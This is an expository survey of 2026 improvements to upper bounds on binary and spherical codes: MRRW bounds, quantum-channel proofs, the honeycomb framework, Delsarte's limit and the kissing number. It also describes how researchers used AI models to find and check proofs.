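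The proof then constructs a map B from the D-dimensional space into n copies of itself. B preserves lengths, and its adjoint, a map in the opposite direction, takes ℓₓ ⊗ u to √Λ·u for every u in the subspace of x. The eigenvector belonging to Λ supplies the weights that give B both properties. Now let

Θₓ = ℓₓ ⊗ Pₓ − √Λ · BPₓ.

The inner product of Θₓ and Θ_y has four terms, tK, −ΛK, −ΛK and ΛK, which add up to (t − Λ)K. The sum of (t − Λ)K over all ordered pairs of codewords is the squared length of the sum of all the Θₓ, so it cannot be negative.

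In Barg's judgement, this makes the step from vectors to subspaces more than a formal generalisation. Harmonic spaces of higher degree were already familiar from semidefinite programs, including Schrijver's of 2005, but in those programs one point stays fixed while the other two vary. According to Barg, nobody had anticipated that a subspace that moves with the codeword would lead back to an ordinary function of the distance between two codewords. That function is t − s times a sum of d_E² squares, and for k ≥ 1 none of these squares would satisfy Delsarte's conditions on its own.

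Barg calls the improvement small but conceptually important, and credits the idea to the AI system, provided that OpenAI's account of how the proof arose is accurate. *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π* (Salmon 2026) extended the argument to more general subspaces within two months of the announcement. *Binary code rate bounds via classical–quantum channels* reached the same curve as κ_H by a different method.

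### From the first MRRW bound to the second

Improving on M₁ does not always improve the record, because M₂ can be lower than M₁. M₂ is the minimum over τ of an expression whose value at the endpoint τ = 1 − 2δ is M₁. At δ = 0.1, for example, κ_H is 0.6998, which is lower than M₁ but higher than M₂ (0.6927).

Like M₂, κ_CW comes from bounding codes inside a layer, the set of all strings with exactly w 1s. If w = αn, the layer contains about 2^(H₂(α)n) of the 2ⁿ strings, so adding 1 − H₂(α) to a bound on the rate inside the layer gives a bound for all codes.

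Inside a layer, each codeword divides the positions into two groups, the w places where it has a 1 and the n − w places where it has a 0. The symmetries of the layer that leave the codeword unchanged can rearrange positions within each group but cannot move them between groups. OpenAI's construction therefore uses two spaces of Boolean harmonics, one of degree p on the 1s and one of degree q on the 0s. It attaches to the codeword the product of these spaces, whose dimension is the product of their dimensions. The layer has its own sequence of levels and its own tridiagonal matrix, which now has entries on the diagonal as well, but the counting proceeds as before.

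Let β = p/n and γ = q/n, and let un be the highest level used. The resulting bound on the rate is

1 − H₂(α) + H₂(u) − αH₂(β/α) − (1 − α)H₂(γ/(1 − α)).

Here 1 − H₂(α) accounts for restricting the code to the layer, H₂(u) is the exponent of the dimension of the whole space, and the last two terms subtract the corresponding exponent for the attached subspace. κ_CW is the infimum of this expression over all choices for which the limiting eigenvalue is greater than 1 − δ/(2α(1 − α)). This threshold replaces s because it is the layer's normalised inner product for two strings at relative distance δ.

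With β = γ = 0, the attached subspace is a line and the bound reduces to the expression in τ whose minimum is M₂. If that minimum occurs at a τ strictly between 0 and 1 − 2δ, raising β and γ from zero to a small ε lowers the bound by about 2ε log₂(1/ε) and adds back only a term proportional to ε, so the result is below M₂ for small enough ε. The minimum never occurs at τ = 0. If it occurs at τ = 1 − 2δ, then M₂ equals M₁, and κ_H is already lower. In either case κ_bin is strictly below M₂.

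### How large the improvement is

The bound falls from 0.250225 to 0.248376 at δ = 0.3, according to Barg's table. The two MRRW bounds coincide at this distance, so 0.250225 was the record. The exponent falls by 0.001849, so if slower-growing factors are ignored, the upper bound on the number of codewords shrinks by a factor of 2^1.849, or about 3.6, at n = 1,000 and by 2^184.9, or about 5 × 10⁵⁵, at n = 100,000. The ignored factors could easily be larger than 3.6, so the figure for n = 1,000 indicates the scale of the gain and is not a proven improvement at that length.

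Barg's table compares κ_H with M₁, or with the Elias–Bassalygo bound where that is lower. For δ below about 0.273, the previous record was M₂, so the table does not show the gain over the record there. At δ = 0.15, the table shows a fall from 0.591857 to 0.577921, but M₂ was already 0.573450, so κ_H alone would not have set a record. The improvement on M₂ comes from κ_CW and is about 0.00066, roughly a twentieth of the fall in the table.

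*The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds* lists M₂ and κ_bin side by side, which allows a comparison with the true record. In the table below, the κ_H values come from Barg, and the last column shows how much of the gap between M₂ and the Gilbert–Varshamov lower bound the new result removes.

| δ | Lower bound | M₂ (old record) | κ_H | κ_bin (new bound) | Reduction | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
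| 0.10 | 0.5310 | 0.692741 | 0.699832 | 0.692557 | 0.000183 | 0.1% |
| 0.15 | 0.3902 | 0.573450 | 0.577921 | 0.572792 | 0.000658 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.2781 | 0.461360 | 0.460900 | 0.459676 | 0.001684 | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.1887 | 0.353711 | 0.350379 | 0.350379 | 0.003331 | 2.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.1187 | 0.250225 | 0.248376 | 0.248376 | 0.001849 | 1.4% |
| 0.35 | 0.0659 | 0.158133 | 0.157506 | 0.157506 | 0.000627 | 0.7% |
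| 0.40 | 0.0290 | 0.081469 | 0.081337 | 0.081337 | 0.000132 | 0.3% |
| 0.45 | 0.0072 | 0.025266 | 0.025257 | 0.025257 | 0.000009 | 0.05% |

κ_bin equals κ_CW at δ = 0.20 and below, and κ_H from δ = 0.25 onwards. The value of κ_CW comes from a numerical search over several parameters, so the exact infimum could be slightly lower. Among these distances, the reduction is largest at δ = 0.25, where the upper bound on the number of codewords shrinks by a factor of about 10 at n = 1,000 and about 10¹⁰⁰ at n = 100,000.

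OpenAI announced the result as "exponentially improved bounds" for binary codes "at any prescribed minimum distance". The improvement is exponential in the technical sense, since the factor grows exponentially with n. But "any prescribed minimum distance" is too broad, because the theorem covers only minimum distances that are a fixed fraction of the length, strictly between 0 and 1/2. It does not apply if, for example, the minimum distance stays at 3 while the length grows.

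The gain is also small in practice. For a code of length 100,000 at δ = 0.3, the upper limit on message length falls from about 25,022 digits to about 24,838, which is still more than twice the length that the Gilbert–Varshamov argument guarantees.

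## Work by others on the same bound, before and after the announcement

Omar Alrabiah and Venkatesan Guruswami, of the University of California, Berkeley, improved both MRRW bounds by a different method. Their paper, *Binary code rate bounds via classical–quantum channels*, appeared on 10 August 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. By their own account, they had obtained all its results before the announcement, and the announcement influenced their decision to publish while they were still developing the method.

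### Turning a decoder into a bound

A code's minimum distance protects against every pattern of sufficiently few errors. Alrabiah and Guruswami use this to show that a receiver can decode every code of relative distance δ over a noisy channel they choose. If a code's rate is above the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which the channel can carry messages reliably, the probability of decoding correctly falls exponentially with the code's length (the strong converse theorem). So if that probability stays above some positive constant, the code's rate can exceed the capacity by at most a term that vanishes as the length grows.

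The receiver does not need the best possible decoder. In the classical version of the argument, it calculates the probability of each codeword given what arrived, then picks one at random with those probabilities. This rule errs at most twice as often as choosing the most probable codeword. Each digit of the chosen word is also random with the correct probabilities for that digit, so one can analyse the errors digit by digit. The most probable codeword, by contrast, can contain a digit that is probably wrong. Suppose the codewords are 000, 110 and 101, the channel flips each digit with probability 3/7, and 000 arrives. The most probable codeword is 000, with probability 8/17, but the first digit is 1 with probability 9/17.

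The new proof uses channels that turn each digit into a quantum state. A pure state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, is a vector of length 1 in two dimensions. If the vectors for 0 and 1 are not perpendicular, no measurement can always tell them apart. The "pretty good measurement" is the quantum version of the random choice above, and it has the same digit-by-digit property.

Let pₑ be the probability that this measurement gets a single digit wrong when 0 and 1 are equally likely, for a channel that treats the two symmetrically. When the receiver decodes a whole codeword, each digit is wrong with probability at most pₑ, because the rest of the output, and any imbalance between 0s and 1s in that position, can only help. On average, the decoded word therefore differs from the transmitted one in at most pₑn places. But a wrong codeword differs from the right one in at least δn places,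 so the probability of choosing a wrong codeword is at most pₑ/δ. If pₑ < δ, the receiver succeeds with probability at least 1 − pₑ/δ, and the strong converse gives

R₂(δ) ≤ the capacity of the channel.

The best bound comes from the channel with the smallest capacity among those with pₑ < δ. Several familiar bounds turn out to belong to simple channels:

| Channel | Effect on each digit | pₑ | Capacity | Resulting bound |
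|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Erases it with probability p | p/2 | 1 − p | Plotkin |
| Symmetric | Flips it with probability p | 2p(1 − p) | 1 − H₂(p) | Elias–Bassalygo |
| Pure-state | Turns 0 into the vector (√(1 − p), √p) and 1 into (√p, √(1 − p)) | p | H₂(1/2 − √(p(1 − p))) | First MRRW |
| Mixed-qubit | Flips it with probability η, then applies the pure-state channel with p = r | (1 − (1 − 2r)(1 − 2η)²)/2 | H₂(a) − H₂(b) | New |

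In the last row, a = 1/2 − √(r(1 − r)) and b = (1 − √(1 − 4η(1 − η)(1 − 2r)²))/2. Channels with two inputs and classical outputs cannot give a better bound than Elias–Bassalygo, so the quantum states are essential to this proof of the MRRW bounds.

First flipping some digits helps by lowering the capacity, but it also raises pₑ, which has to stay below δ. At δ = 0.3, the pure-state channel alone gives a capacity of 0.2502. Reducing its parameter from 0.3 to about 0.2925 raises the capacity to 0.2652 but lowers pₑ, which allows some flips. Flipping about 0.9% of the digits brings pₑ back up to 0.3 and lowers the capacity by 0.0168, to 0.2484.

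Alrabiah and Guruswami improve the second MRRW bound, M₂, by adding a hidden bit m that is 1 with probability α. The channel outputs the sum of m and the transmitted digit (with 1 + 1 = 0), together with a quantum state that depends on m. If that state comes from the pure-state channel, the resulting bound is exactly M₂. The mixed-qubit channel gives a bound strictly below M₂ for every δ between 0 and 1/2.

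The method can also use extra information about a code. For low-density parity-check codes whose defining equations each involve at most three digits, Alrabiah and Guruswami include one such equation in the argument. This gives a bound below M₁ at every δ, and below Shangguan and Yang's earlier bound for δ from 1/6 up to 1/2.

### Why the two improvements coincide

At δ = 0.3, OpenAI's κ_H is also 0.2484, with the same two terms, 0.2652 and 0.0168. Alrabiah and Guruswami reported that a check with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had suggested that the two improvements of the first MRRW bound match, but they had not verified this. Barg proved that the two improvements are the same function of δ.

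A change of variables shows that both proofs minimise H₂(a) − H₂(b) along the same curve. With a and b defined as above, choosing η so that pₑ = δ gives Γ_H(a, b) = 1 − 2δ, which is the boundary of the condition in OpenAI's formula.

According to Barg, the channel proof, like OpenAI's, limits how many moving subspaces fit into one large space. The average output for n random digits lies almost entirely in a space of about 2^(H₂(a)n) dimensions. Because of the flips, the output for one codeword is a random mixture of pure states, spread over about 2^(H₂(b)n) of these dimensions. Changing the codeword moves this smaller subspace but not the large space. The two dimensions have the same exponents as in OpenAI's construction, and in both proofs their ratio limits the number of codewords. With η = 0 there is no mixture, each subspace shrinks to a line, and the bound is M₁.

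OpenAI's inequality is exact for codes of any length, whereas the channel argument relies on properties that hold with high probability in long codes. The two proofs also give different improvements of the second MRRW bound. In *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds*, Gay, Jeronimo and Liu proved that OpenAI's κ_bin is never larger than the bound from the masked mixed-qubit channel, so OpenAI's result is at least as strong at every δ.

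### The honeycomb framework

Gay, Jeronimo and Liu published their honeycomb framework later in August and obtained a smaller exponent than OpenAI's. OpenAI's construction for the set of all binary strings uses a sequence of levels, each containing one copy of a space of Boolean harmonics. The symmetries of the set, which rearrange positions and flip digits, also act on many other spaces that contain a copy of the same harmonics. The first level of the honeycomb framework includes a large family of these spaces, so a three-dimensional network replaces the single sequence.

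The resulting exponent, κ_HC, is the infimum of

H₂(x) + (1 − x)H₂(η) + xH₂(ρ) − H₂(z)

over the choices of the four parameters for which the network's limiting eigenvalue exceeds 1 − 2δ. (Here η is a parameter of the network and has nothing to do with flipped digits.) The first three terms measure the large space, and the last measures the attached subspace. Setting η = ρ = 0 leaves H₂(x) − H₂(z), which is OpenAI's formula for κ_H. Allowing positive values enlarges the space but also raises the eigenvalue, and Gay, Jeronimo and Liu proved that the trade is worthwhile at every δ, so κ_HC is always strictly below κ_H.

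At δ = 0.25, κ_HC is 0.349630, smaller than κ_bin at 0.350379. At δ = 0.10, κ_HC is 0.692741, the same as M₂ to six decimal places, and κ_bin is smaller at 0.692557. This is because κ_bin at small distances comes from OpenAI's separate construction for fixed-weight strings, which have a fixed number of 1s. Gay, Jeronimo and Liu therefore took the smaller of κ_HC and OpenAI's fixed-weight exponent as their final bound.

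They also found a family of channels that continues beyond this first level. Each channel comes from two symmetric matrices K and L with no negative eigenvalues, whose traces add to 1. Its error rate is 1/2 − tr(K^(1/2)L^(1/2)), and its capacity is S(K) + S(L) − S(K + L), where S(A) = −tr(A log₂ A). The best bound is M₁ when K and L are single numbers and exactly κ_HC when they are 2 × 2 matrices. Larger matrices allow further improvements.

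### The exact limit of Delsarte's program

The next question was how low such improvements could bring the bound within Delsarte's linear program. The program's optimum is the smallest bound it can give, and R_D(δ) denotes the exponential growth rate of that optimum. Until September 2026, nobody knew the exact value of R_D(δ) at any δ between 0 and 1/2.

Salmon (2026), in *The Half-Rate Linear Programming Bound for Binary Codes Is 1/2 − 1/π*, found the first such value, R_D = 1/2 at δ = 1/2 − 1/π (about 0.1817). The proof of the upper bound uses the matrix family of Gay, Jeronimo and Liu. Salmon showed that the bounds from this family also apply to Delsarte's optimum, and constructed N-qubit channels that approach the value 1/2 as N grows.

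The lower half shows that the program can do no better. It concerns functions of distance that equal plus or minus their own Krawtchouk transform, the counterpart of the Fourier transform for this problem. Suppose such a function is not identically zero, vanishes at distance 0 and is never negative from distance r onwards. Salmon proved that the smallest possible r is about (1/2 − 1/π)n. If Delsarte's program gave a rate below 1/2 at this relative distance, there would be such a function with a smaller r. The argument is the binary counterpart of one that OpenAI used for sphere packing in another chapter of its manuscript.

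Two weeks later, Salmon (2026), in *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*, determined R_D(δ) for every δ between 0 and 1/2. The formula uses two standard functions called complete elliptic integrals,

K(μ) = ∫ dθ/√(1 − μ² sin²θ) and E(μ) = ∫ √(1 − μ² sin²θ) dθ,

with θ running from 0 to π/2. For 0 < μ < 1, let μ′ = √(1 − μ²) and

B(μ) = (ln μ)/4 + μ′²K(μ)K(μ′)/(2π).

For δ above 1/2 − 1/π, the distance and the rate are then

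δ = 1/2 − (E(μ) − μ′²K(μ))/(πμ) and R_D(δ) = 1/2 − B(μ)/ln 2.

For smaller δ, they are δ = 1/2 − E(μ)/π and R_D(δ) = 1/2 + B(μ)/ln 2.

For δ = 0.25, solving the first equation numerically gives μ ≈ 0.8735, for which K(μ) ≈ 2.1805 and K(μ′) ≈ 1.6788. Then B(μ) ≈ −0.0338 + 0.1381 = 0.1043, and the rate is 0.5 − 0.1043/0.6931, or about 0.3496.

Since Delsarte's optimum is an upper bound on the size of every code, R_D is also an upper bound on R₂. As of early December 2026, it is the best one known for general binary codes. The table uses Salmon's figures to compare it with earlier bounds. The last column shows the fraction of the possible reduction from M₂ to R_D that OpenAI's bound had already achieved.

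| δ | Lower bound | M₂ (1977) | OpenAI, κ_bin | Honeycomb, κ_HC | R_D (current record) | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7136 | 0.825137 | 0.825115 | 0.825137 | 0.825113 | 92% |
| 0.10 | 0.5310 | 0.692741 | 0.692557 | 0.692741 | 0.692525 | 85% |
| 0.1817 | 0.3162 | 0.501780 | 0.500555 | 0.500348 | 0.500000 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 0.1887 | 0.353711 | 0.350379 | 0.349630 | 0.349599 | 81% |
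| 0.35 | 0.0659 | 0.158133 | 0.157506 | 0.157458 | 0.157457 | 93% |
| 0.45 | 0.0072 | 0.025266 | 0.025257 | 0.025257 | 0.025257 | 99% |

OpenAI's bound was beaten within weeks at most of these distances, but it had already achieved most of the improvement possible with Delsarte's program. That improvement was small largely because M₂ was already within about 0.004 of the program's optimum at every distance in the table.

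### What a better bound would need

Delsarte's program cannot improve the exponent any further. Moving subspaces and the honeycomb networks both produce functions that satisfy Delsarte's conditions, so R_D limits them too. Salmon found that the channel method's bounds approach R_D but never go below it when the output states can have any number of dimensions. This answered a question Barg had asked about the method, which had seemed as if it might escape the limit.

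Most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds remains. At δ = 0.25, the 2026 work lowered the upper bound from 0.3537 to 0.3496, closing about 2.5% of the gap to the Gilbert–Varshamov lower bound of 0.1887. At the other five distances in the table, it closed less than 1%. For codes of length 1,000 at δ = 0.25, the two bounds on the number of codewords still differ by a factor of about 3 × 10⁴⁸, ignoring slower-growing terms. The lower bound's exponent has not changed. In November, *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (2026) improved the lower bound by a factor of order n, which does not affect the rate in the limit.

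A better upper bound requires constraints that Delsarte's inequalities leave out, such as those on triples or larger sets of codewords. Gay, Jeronimo and Liu add such constraints to their framework and prove that, for each n and d, enough of them give the exact value of A₂(n, d). But the number needed may grow with n, and the theorem gives no new exponent, so such programs are still hard to analyse for long codes.

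Alrabiah and Guruswami raise another possibility for linear codes. Suppose a channel flips each digit with a probability slightly below δ, and the receiver chooses the most probable codeword. They ask whether the receiver is correct with high probability for every linear code of relative distance δ. If so, the strong converse would limit the rate to 1 − H₂(δ), and the Gilbert–Varshamov bound would be exact for linear codes. The best general guarantee covers flip probabilities only up to (1 − √(1 − 2δ))/2, which is about 0.184 at δ = 0.3. A proof would have to use more than the digit-by-digit error rate of the pretty good measurement, since bounds based on that rate alone cannot improve on R_D.

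### Fixed weights and larger alphabets

*Envelopes of upper bounds for nonbinary constant-weight and constant-composition codes* improved OpenAI's bound for codes in which every word has the same number of 1s by combining it with a counting inequality that Levenshtein published in 1971. For δ = 0.1 and words in which 20% of the symbols are 1s, this lowers the exponent from 0.4204 to 0.4145. The inequality converts a bound for one weight (number of 1s) into a bound for another by adding suitable strings to the codewords. It does not improve the general-code bound obtained by averaging over all positions of a layer.

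Alrabiah and Guruswami had already extended their channel method to larger alphabets, for channels that treat the symbols symmetrically. Akhiiarov, Boyvalenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum channel bounds for constant-composition codes*, removed the symmetry condition and adapted the method to codes in which every word contains each symbol a prescribed number of times. Their numerical searches improved the known bounds throughout the ranges they tested for alphabets of three or more symbols. They also proved that allowing the output states to spread over one more dimension always strictly lowers the bound, even if the channel may also send a classical label. For binary codes, channels with any fixed limit on that dimension therefore approach R_D without reaching it.

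### How the authors used AI

Alrabiah and Guruswami had been looking for a quantum proof of the first MRRW bound after noticing that the bound's formula resembled one for the pure-state channel. Working with several versions of GPT-5, they found the step that turns a low digit error rate into successful decoding. They then showed their new proof for linear codes to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and asked whether the same approach could recover or improve the second MRRW bound. The model suggested the mixed-qubit channel but gave no proof. In this work too, the idea that lowered the exponent came from an OpenAI model, although the researchers had built the framework and asked the question.

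Salmon credits GPT-5.6 Sol especially with suggesting the N-qubit construction in the September paper, and also used it to write some of the proofs and draft the text. For the exact formula in October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "with light direction from the author", recast the September result as a problem in potential theory that extends to every distance. Salmon had first tried to strengthen older arguments with Sol and Astra. Barg used Claude Opus 5 to help interpret the two August proofs and to review a draft. *Envelopes of upper bounds for nonbinary constant-weight and constant-composition codes* acknowledges ChatGPT Pro for refining proofs and checking calculations.

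## Spherical codes and the number of spheres that can touch one

The same chapter of OpenAI's manuscript improves a bound that had stood since 1978 on spherical codes, whose points lie on the unit sphere in n-dimensional space, any two at least an angle θ apart. The inner product of two points, taken as vectors of length 1, is the cosine of the angle between them, so for any two different points it is at most s = cos θ. If A(n, s) is the largest possible number of points, the rate is

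R_sph(s) = lim sup (1/n) log₂ A(n, s) as n → ∞.

At 90°, where s = 0, at most 2n points fit, so the rate is zero. At any smaller angle, the number of points can grow exponentially with n.

Such codes describe signals on channels that carry real numbers rather than bits, such as a radio link. A signal is a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, and noise shifts each coordinate a little. If all signals have equal energy, they lie on a sphere centred at the origin. *An Improved Sphere-Packing Bound for Finite-Length Codes on Symmetric Memoryless Channels* describes a 1959 bound by Shannon for this setting. Points at angle θ on the unit sphere are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, so a receiver that picks the nearest signal is right whenever the noise moves the point by less than sin(θ/2). Cohn considers communication over noisy channels the most important practical reason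 to study sphere packing (*Packing, coding, and ground states*, 2016).

Every binary code is also a spherical code. Replacing each 0 by 1/√n and each 1 by −1/√n puts the codewords on the unit sphere, where two codewords at relative distance δ have inner product s = 1 − 2δ. Upper bounds for the sphere therefore hold for binary codes, but they are weaker. At δ = 0.25, the 1978 bound limits the rate to 0.4009, while the second MRRW bound limits it to 0.3537.

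### The kissing number

The kissing number in n dimensions is the largest number of equal, non-overlapping spheres that can all touch one more sphere of the same size. If all the spheres have radius 1, the outer centres are at distance 2 from the middle one and at least 2 from one another. Seen from the middle, they are at least 60° apart, so the kissing number is A(n, 1/2).

In the plane, the answer is 6. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed the three-dimensional case in 1694. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) recounts that Newton held that the answer was 12, while Gregory suspected 13. Newton was right, though the first complete proof dates from 1953. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, where it is 2, 6, 12, 24, 240 and 196,560 respectively.

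Delsarte's method settles the problem in dimensions 8 and 24. On the sphere, Gegenbauer polynomials replace the Krawtchouk polynomials, and the function f must satisfy f(t) ≤ 0 for all inner products t from −1 to s. The conditions on the coefficients are as before, and the bound is f(1)/f₀, where f₀ is the constant coefficient. Bockhaus and Glazyrin give the short proof in *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (2026) and credit the method's application to these two dimensions to Odlyzko and Sloane and, independently, to Levenshtein.

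For dimension 8, a suitable polynomial is

f(t) = t²(t + 1)(t + 1/2)²(t − 1/2),

which is zero or negative up to t = 1/2. Its value at 1 is 9/4. The coefficient f₀ is the average of f(t) when t is the inner product of a fixed point and a random point on the sphere. In eight dimensions, t², t⁴ and t⁶ have averages 1/8, 3/80 and 1/64, and odd powers average to zero, which gives f₀ = 3/320. The bound is (9/4)/(3/320) = 240, and a lattice called E₈ has exactly 240 spheres touching each one. No such coincidence is known in most dimensions. Even in dimension 5, the exact kissing number is an open problem.

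### The bound of 1978

For large n, Gilbert's argument for binary codes also gives a lower bound for spherical codes. Each chosen point rules out a cap of angular radius θ, which covers roughly a fraction (sin θ)ⁿ of the sphere. The rate is therefore at least −log₂ sin θ, or 0.2075 at 60°.

Grigory Kabatianskii and Vladimir Levenshtein proved the upper bound with Delsarte's method. Their bound involves spherical harmonics of degree m, which are the degree-m polynomials that satisfy Laplace's equation, restricted to the sphere. Degree 0 gives the constants and degree 1 the linear functions. If m = un, these harmonics form a space of dimension about 2^(H_sph(u)n), where

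H_sph(u) = (1 + u) log₂(1 + u) − u log₂ u.

Applied to the whole sphere, the bound is

R_sph(s) ≤ H_sph(a₀(s)), with a₀(s) = (1/√(1 − s²) − 1)/2.

At 60°, a₀ is about 0.0774 and the exponent is 0.4014.

Restricting the code to a spherical cap improves this. Some cap of angular radius φ contains at least its proportional share of the points, about a fraction (sin φ)ⁿ, and in high dimensions nearly all of a cap's area lies close to its rim. Projecting points on the rim onto a sphere of one dimension less increases the angles between them, so the maximum inner product falls from s to some t, where

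sin² φ = (1 − s)/(1 − t).

A bound B(t) on the rate at the larger angle therefore gives a bound of B(t) + ½ log₂((1 − t)/(1 − s)) at the original angle. Taking t = 0 gives 0.5 for the kissing problem. The best choice for Kabatianskii and Levenshtein's bound is t ≈ 0.454 (an angle of about 63°), which gives 0.3375 + 0.0634 = 0.4009. This exponent, 0.400944 to six places, was the record.

Later improvements changed only constant factors. Cohn and Zhao improved the constant for sphere packing in *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes* (2012), and Sardari and Zargar improved the constants for both problems in *New upper bounds for spherical codes and packings* (2020).

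### Harmonics on the perpendicular directions

OpenAI's proof adapts the moving-subspace argument from binary codes. In each degree, exactly one harmonic, up to scaling, depends only on the angle to a given code point *x*. The classical proof combines these harmonics, for degrees up to *an*, into a single vector. The new proof instead uses a space of harmonics on the directions perpendicular to *x*.

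On a globe with x at the north pole, the directions perpendicular to x form the equator. The classical harmonics depend only on latitude, while the new ones are a function of latitude multiplied by a wave that goes up and down k times around the equator. In three dimensions there are two independent waves for each k ≥ 1, a sine and a cosine. In n dimensions, with k = bn, the degree-k harmonics on the perpendicular directions form a space of dimension about 2^(H_sph(b)n). For each degree ℓ ≥ k, the space of degree-ℓ harmonics on the full sphere contains exactly one copy of this space.

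As before, the size of the code is limited by the dimension of the whole space divided by that of the attached subspace, provided that an eigenvalue exceeds s. With

Γ_row(a, b) = (a − b)(1 + a + b) / ((1 + 2a)√(a(1 + a))) and

Φ_row(a, b) = H_sph(a) − H_sph(b),

the theorem is that R_sph(s) ≤ Φ_row(a, b) whenever 0 ≤ b < a and 2Γ_row(a, b) > s. Setting b = 0 gives back the classical bound for the whole sphere.

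For the kissing number, 2Γ_row must exceed 0.5. Good values are *a* just above 0.086 and *b* ≈ 0.0038. The whole space then has exponent 0.4337 and the attached subspace has exponent 0.0364, which leaves 0.3973. The drop from 0.4009 to 0.3973 is already most of the improvement.

### The hierarchy

The one-row construction, as OpenAI calls it, discards part of each vector. The proof uses n copies of every space of harmonics, one for each coordinate. Under rotations, the n copies of the degree-i harmonics split into the harmonics of degrees i − 1 and i + 1 and a third space, which consists of tensors (arrays of numbers that transform with the coordinates) rather than ordinary functions on the sphere. The discarded part is the component in this third space. At the top degree, its share of the squared length tends to b(1 + b)/(a(1 + a)), and the limiting eigenvalue is smaller by the same proportion,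 about 4% in the kissing example. When b = 0, as in the classical proof, the share is zero.

Level 1 of the hierarchy keeps these tensor spaces but labels each with two whole numbers, so the chain of degrees becomes a two-dimensional grid. The grid's extra links raise the eigenvalue, while the attached subspace stays the same. The whole space becomes larger, but OpenAI proved that the gain from the higher eigenvalue always outweighs the loss from the larger space.

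Higher levels attach more complicated tensor spaces to each point. At level r, a list of r numbers describes the attached subspace, and a list of r + 1 numbers describes each part of the surrounding space. The numbers in the two lists alternate in size. The parts form a grid with r + 1 directions. The exponent is the sum of H_sph(x/n) over the numbers x in the longer list, minus the same sum over the shorter list. At level 0 the shorter list is empty, and the construction is the classical one. OpenAI proved that each level gives a strictly smaller exponent than the previous level at every fixed angle between 0° and 90°, with or without the restriction to a cap.

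This is simple on the sphere because each surrounding space contains at most one copy of the attached space, so every link in the grid is a single number. For binary strings, a surrounding space can contain several copies, so the links can be matrices.

### What happens to the kissing number

| Bound on the kissing number | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.2075 |
| Kabatianskii–Levenshtein, whole sphere | 0.4014 |
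| Kabatianskii–Levenshtein, with cap | 0.400944 |
| OpenAI, one-row construction | 0.3973 |
| OpenAI, level 1 | 0.39663 |
| OpenAI, level 2 | 0.39661 |
| Exact limit of Delsarte's program | 0.396601 |

The level-1 figure and the limit are Salmon's, converted to base-2 logarithms. The exponent falls by 0.004334, from 0.400944 to 0.39661. In dimension 1,000, ignoring lower-order terms, this reduces the upper bound by a factor of 2^4.334, or about 20, from 5 × 10¹²⁰ to 2.5 × 10¹¹⁹. The lower bound is about 3 × 10⁶², so the two bounds still differ by a factor of nearly 10⁵⁷. The new result removes about 2% of the gap between their exponents.

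The ignored terms can be much larger than 20. In dimension 24, the expression 2^(0.39661n) is about 730, far below the kissing number of 196,560. The new exponent therefore can't be used to estimate the kissing number in dimensions where people can hope to calculate it.

The exponent also applies to the average number of contacts per ball in packings of balls of different sizes. The kissing number is the most balls of equal or larger size that any ball can touch. By assigning each contact to the smaller of the two balls, Bockhaus and Glazyrin show that this average is at most twice the kissing number, and the factor of two does not change the exponent.

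### Later bounds and sphere packing

By October 2026, Salmon had improved the spherical bounds again by finding the exact rate of Delsarte's program at every angle below 90°. The upper half of the proof builds on OpenAI's hierarchy. At the kissing angle, the further gain over level 2 is less than 0.00001. It is somewhat larger at small angles, as the comparison with level 1 shows:

| Angle | s | Lower bound | 1978 record | OpenAI, level 1 | Delsarte limit |
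|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5° | 0.25 | 0.0466 | 0.12109 | 0.12076 | 0.12076 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.2075 | 0.40094 | 0.39663 | 0.39660 |
| 41.4° | 0.75 | 0.5963 | 0.90094 | 0.89580 | 0.89560 |
| 25.8° | 0.90 | 1.1980 | 1.56191 | 1.55677 | 1.55656 |

As with binary codes, any further reduction of the exponent for general spherical codes will need constraints that Delsarte's program leaves out.

At small angles, the total reduction settles at about 0.0053, which is also the gain for sphere packing, the problem of filling as much of n-dimensional space as possible with equal balls. The 1978 work implied that the filled fraction is at most about 2^(−0.5991n). The new bound is about 2^(−0.6044n), the first general improvement of the exponent since then. In dimension 1,000, this lowers the bound by a factor of about 40. Another chapter of the manuscript, the one involved in the dispute over credit,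 proves the same bound directly. The densest packings known to exist in all high dimensions fill a fraction that exceeds 2^(−n) only by a factor of order n² log log n, according to *A cyclotomic gluing construction for lattice sphere packings* (Gargava, Gröbner and Simkin, 2026).

Salmon reports that Kominers also used the functions from that other chapter to lower the exponent in the kissing bound to 0.3956 when the spheres are centred on the points of a lattice. This is below the limit of Delsarte's program for general spherical codes. The argument can go below that limit because it uses the arrangement of the whole packing, not just the spheres around one centre.

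The kissing exponent also matters for algorithms called lattice sieves, which search for short lattice vectors by keeping a long list of vectors and subtracting pairs. If two vectors of equal length are less than 60° apart, their difference is shorter than either. A list of equally long vectors in which no pair has a shorter difference is therefore a spherical code at 60°, and the kissing number limits how many vectors it can contain. *A Note on Sphere Packing Bounds for Tuple Lattice Sieving* (2026) applies OpenAI's bound to lattice sieves, including those that combine more than two vectors at a time.

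## The permanent: how large a formula must be

In Chapter 5 of its manuscript, OpenAI proved lower bounds on the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent.

For the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent ad + bc differs from the determinant ad − bc only in a sign. In general, each term is a product of n entries, one from each row and no two from the same column, and the permanent adds up all n! of these products. For a matrix with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i),

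permanent = aei + afh + bdi + bfg + cdh + ceg,

determinant = aei − afh − bdi + bfg + cdh − ceg.

If the entries are the numbers 1 to 9 in order, the permanent is 45 + 48 + 72 + 84 + 96 + 105 = 450, while the determinant is 0.

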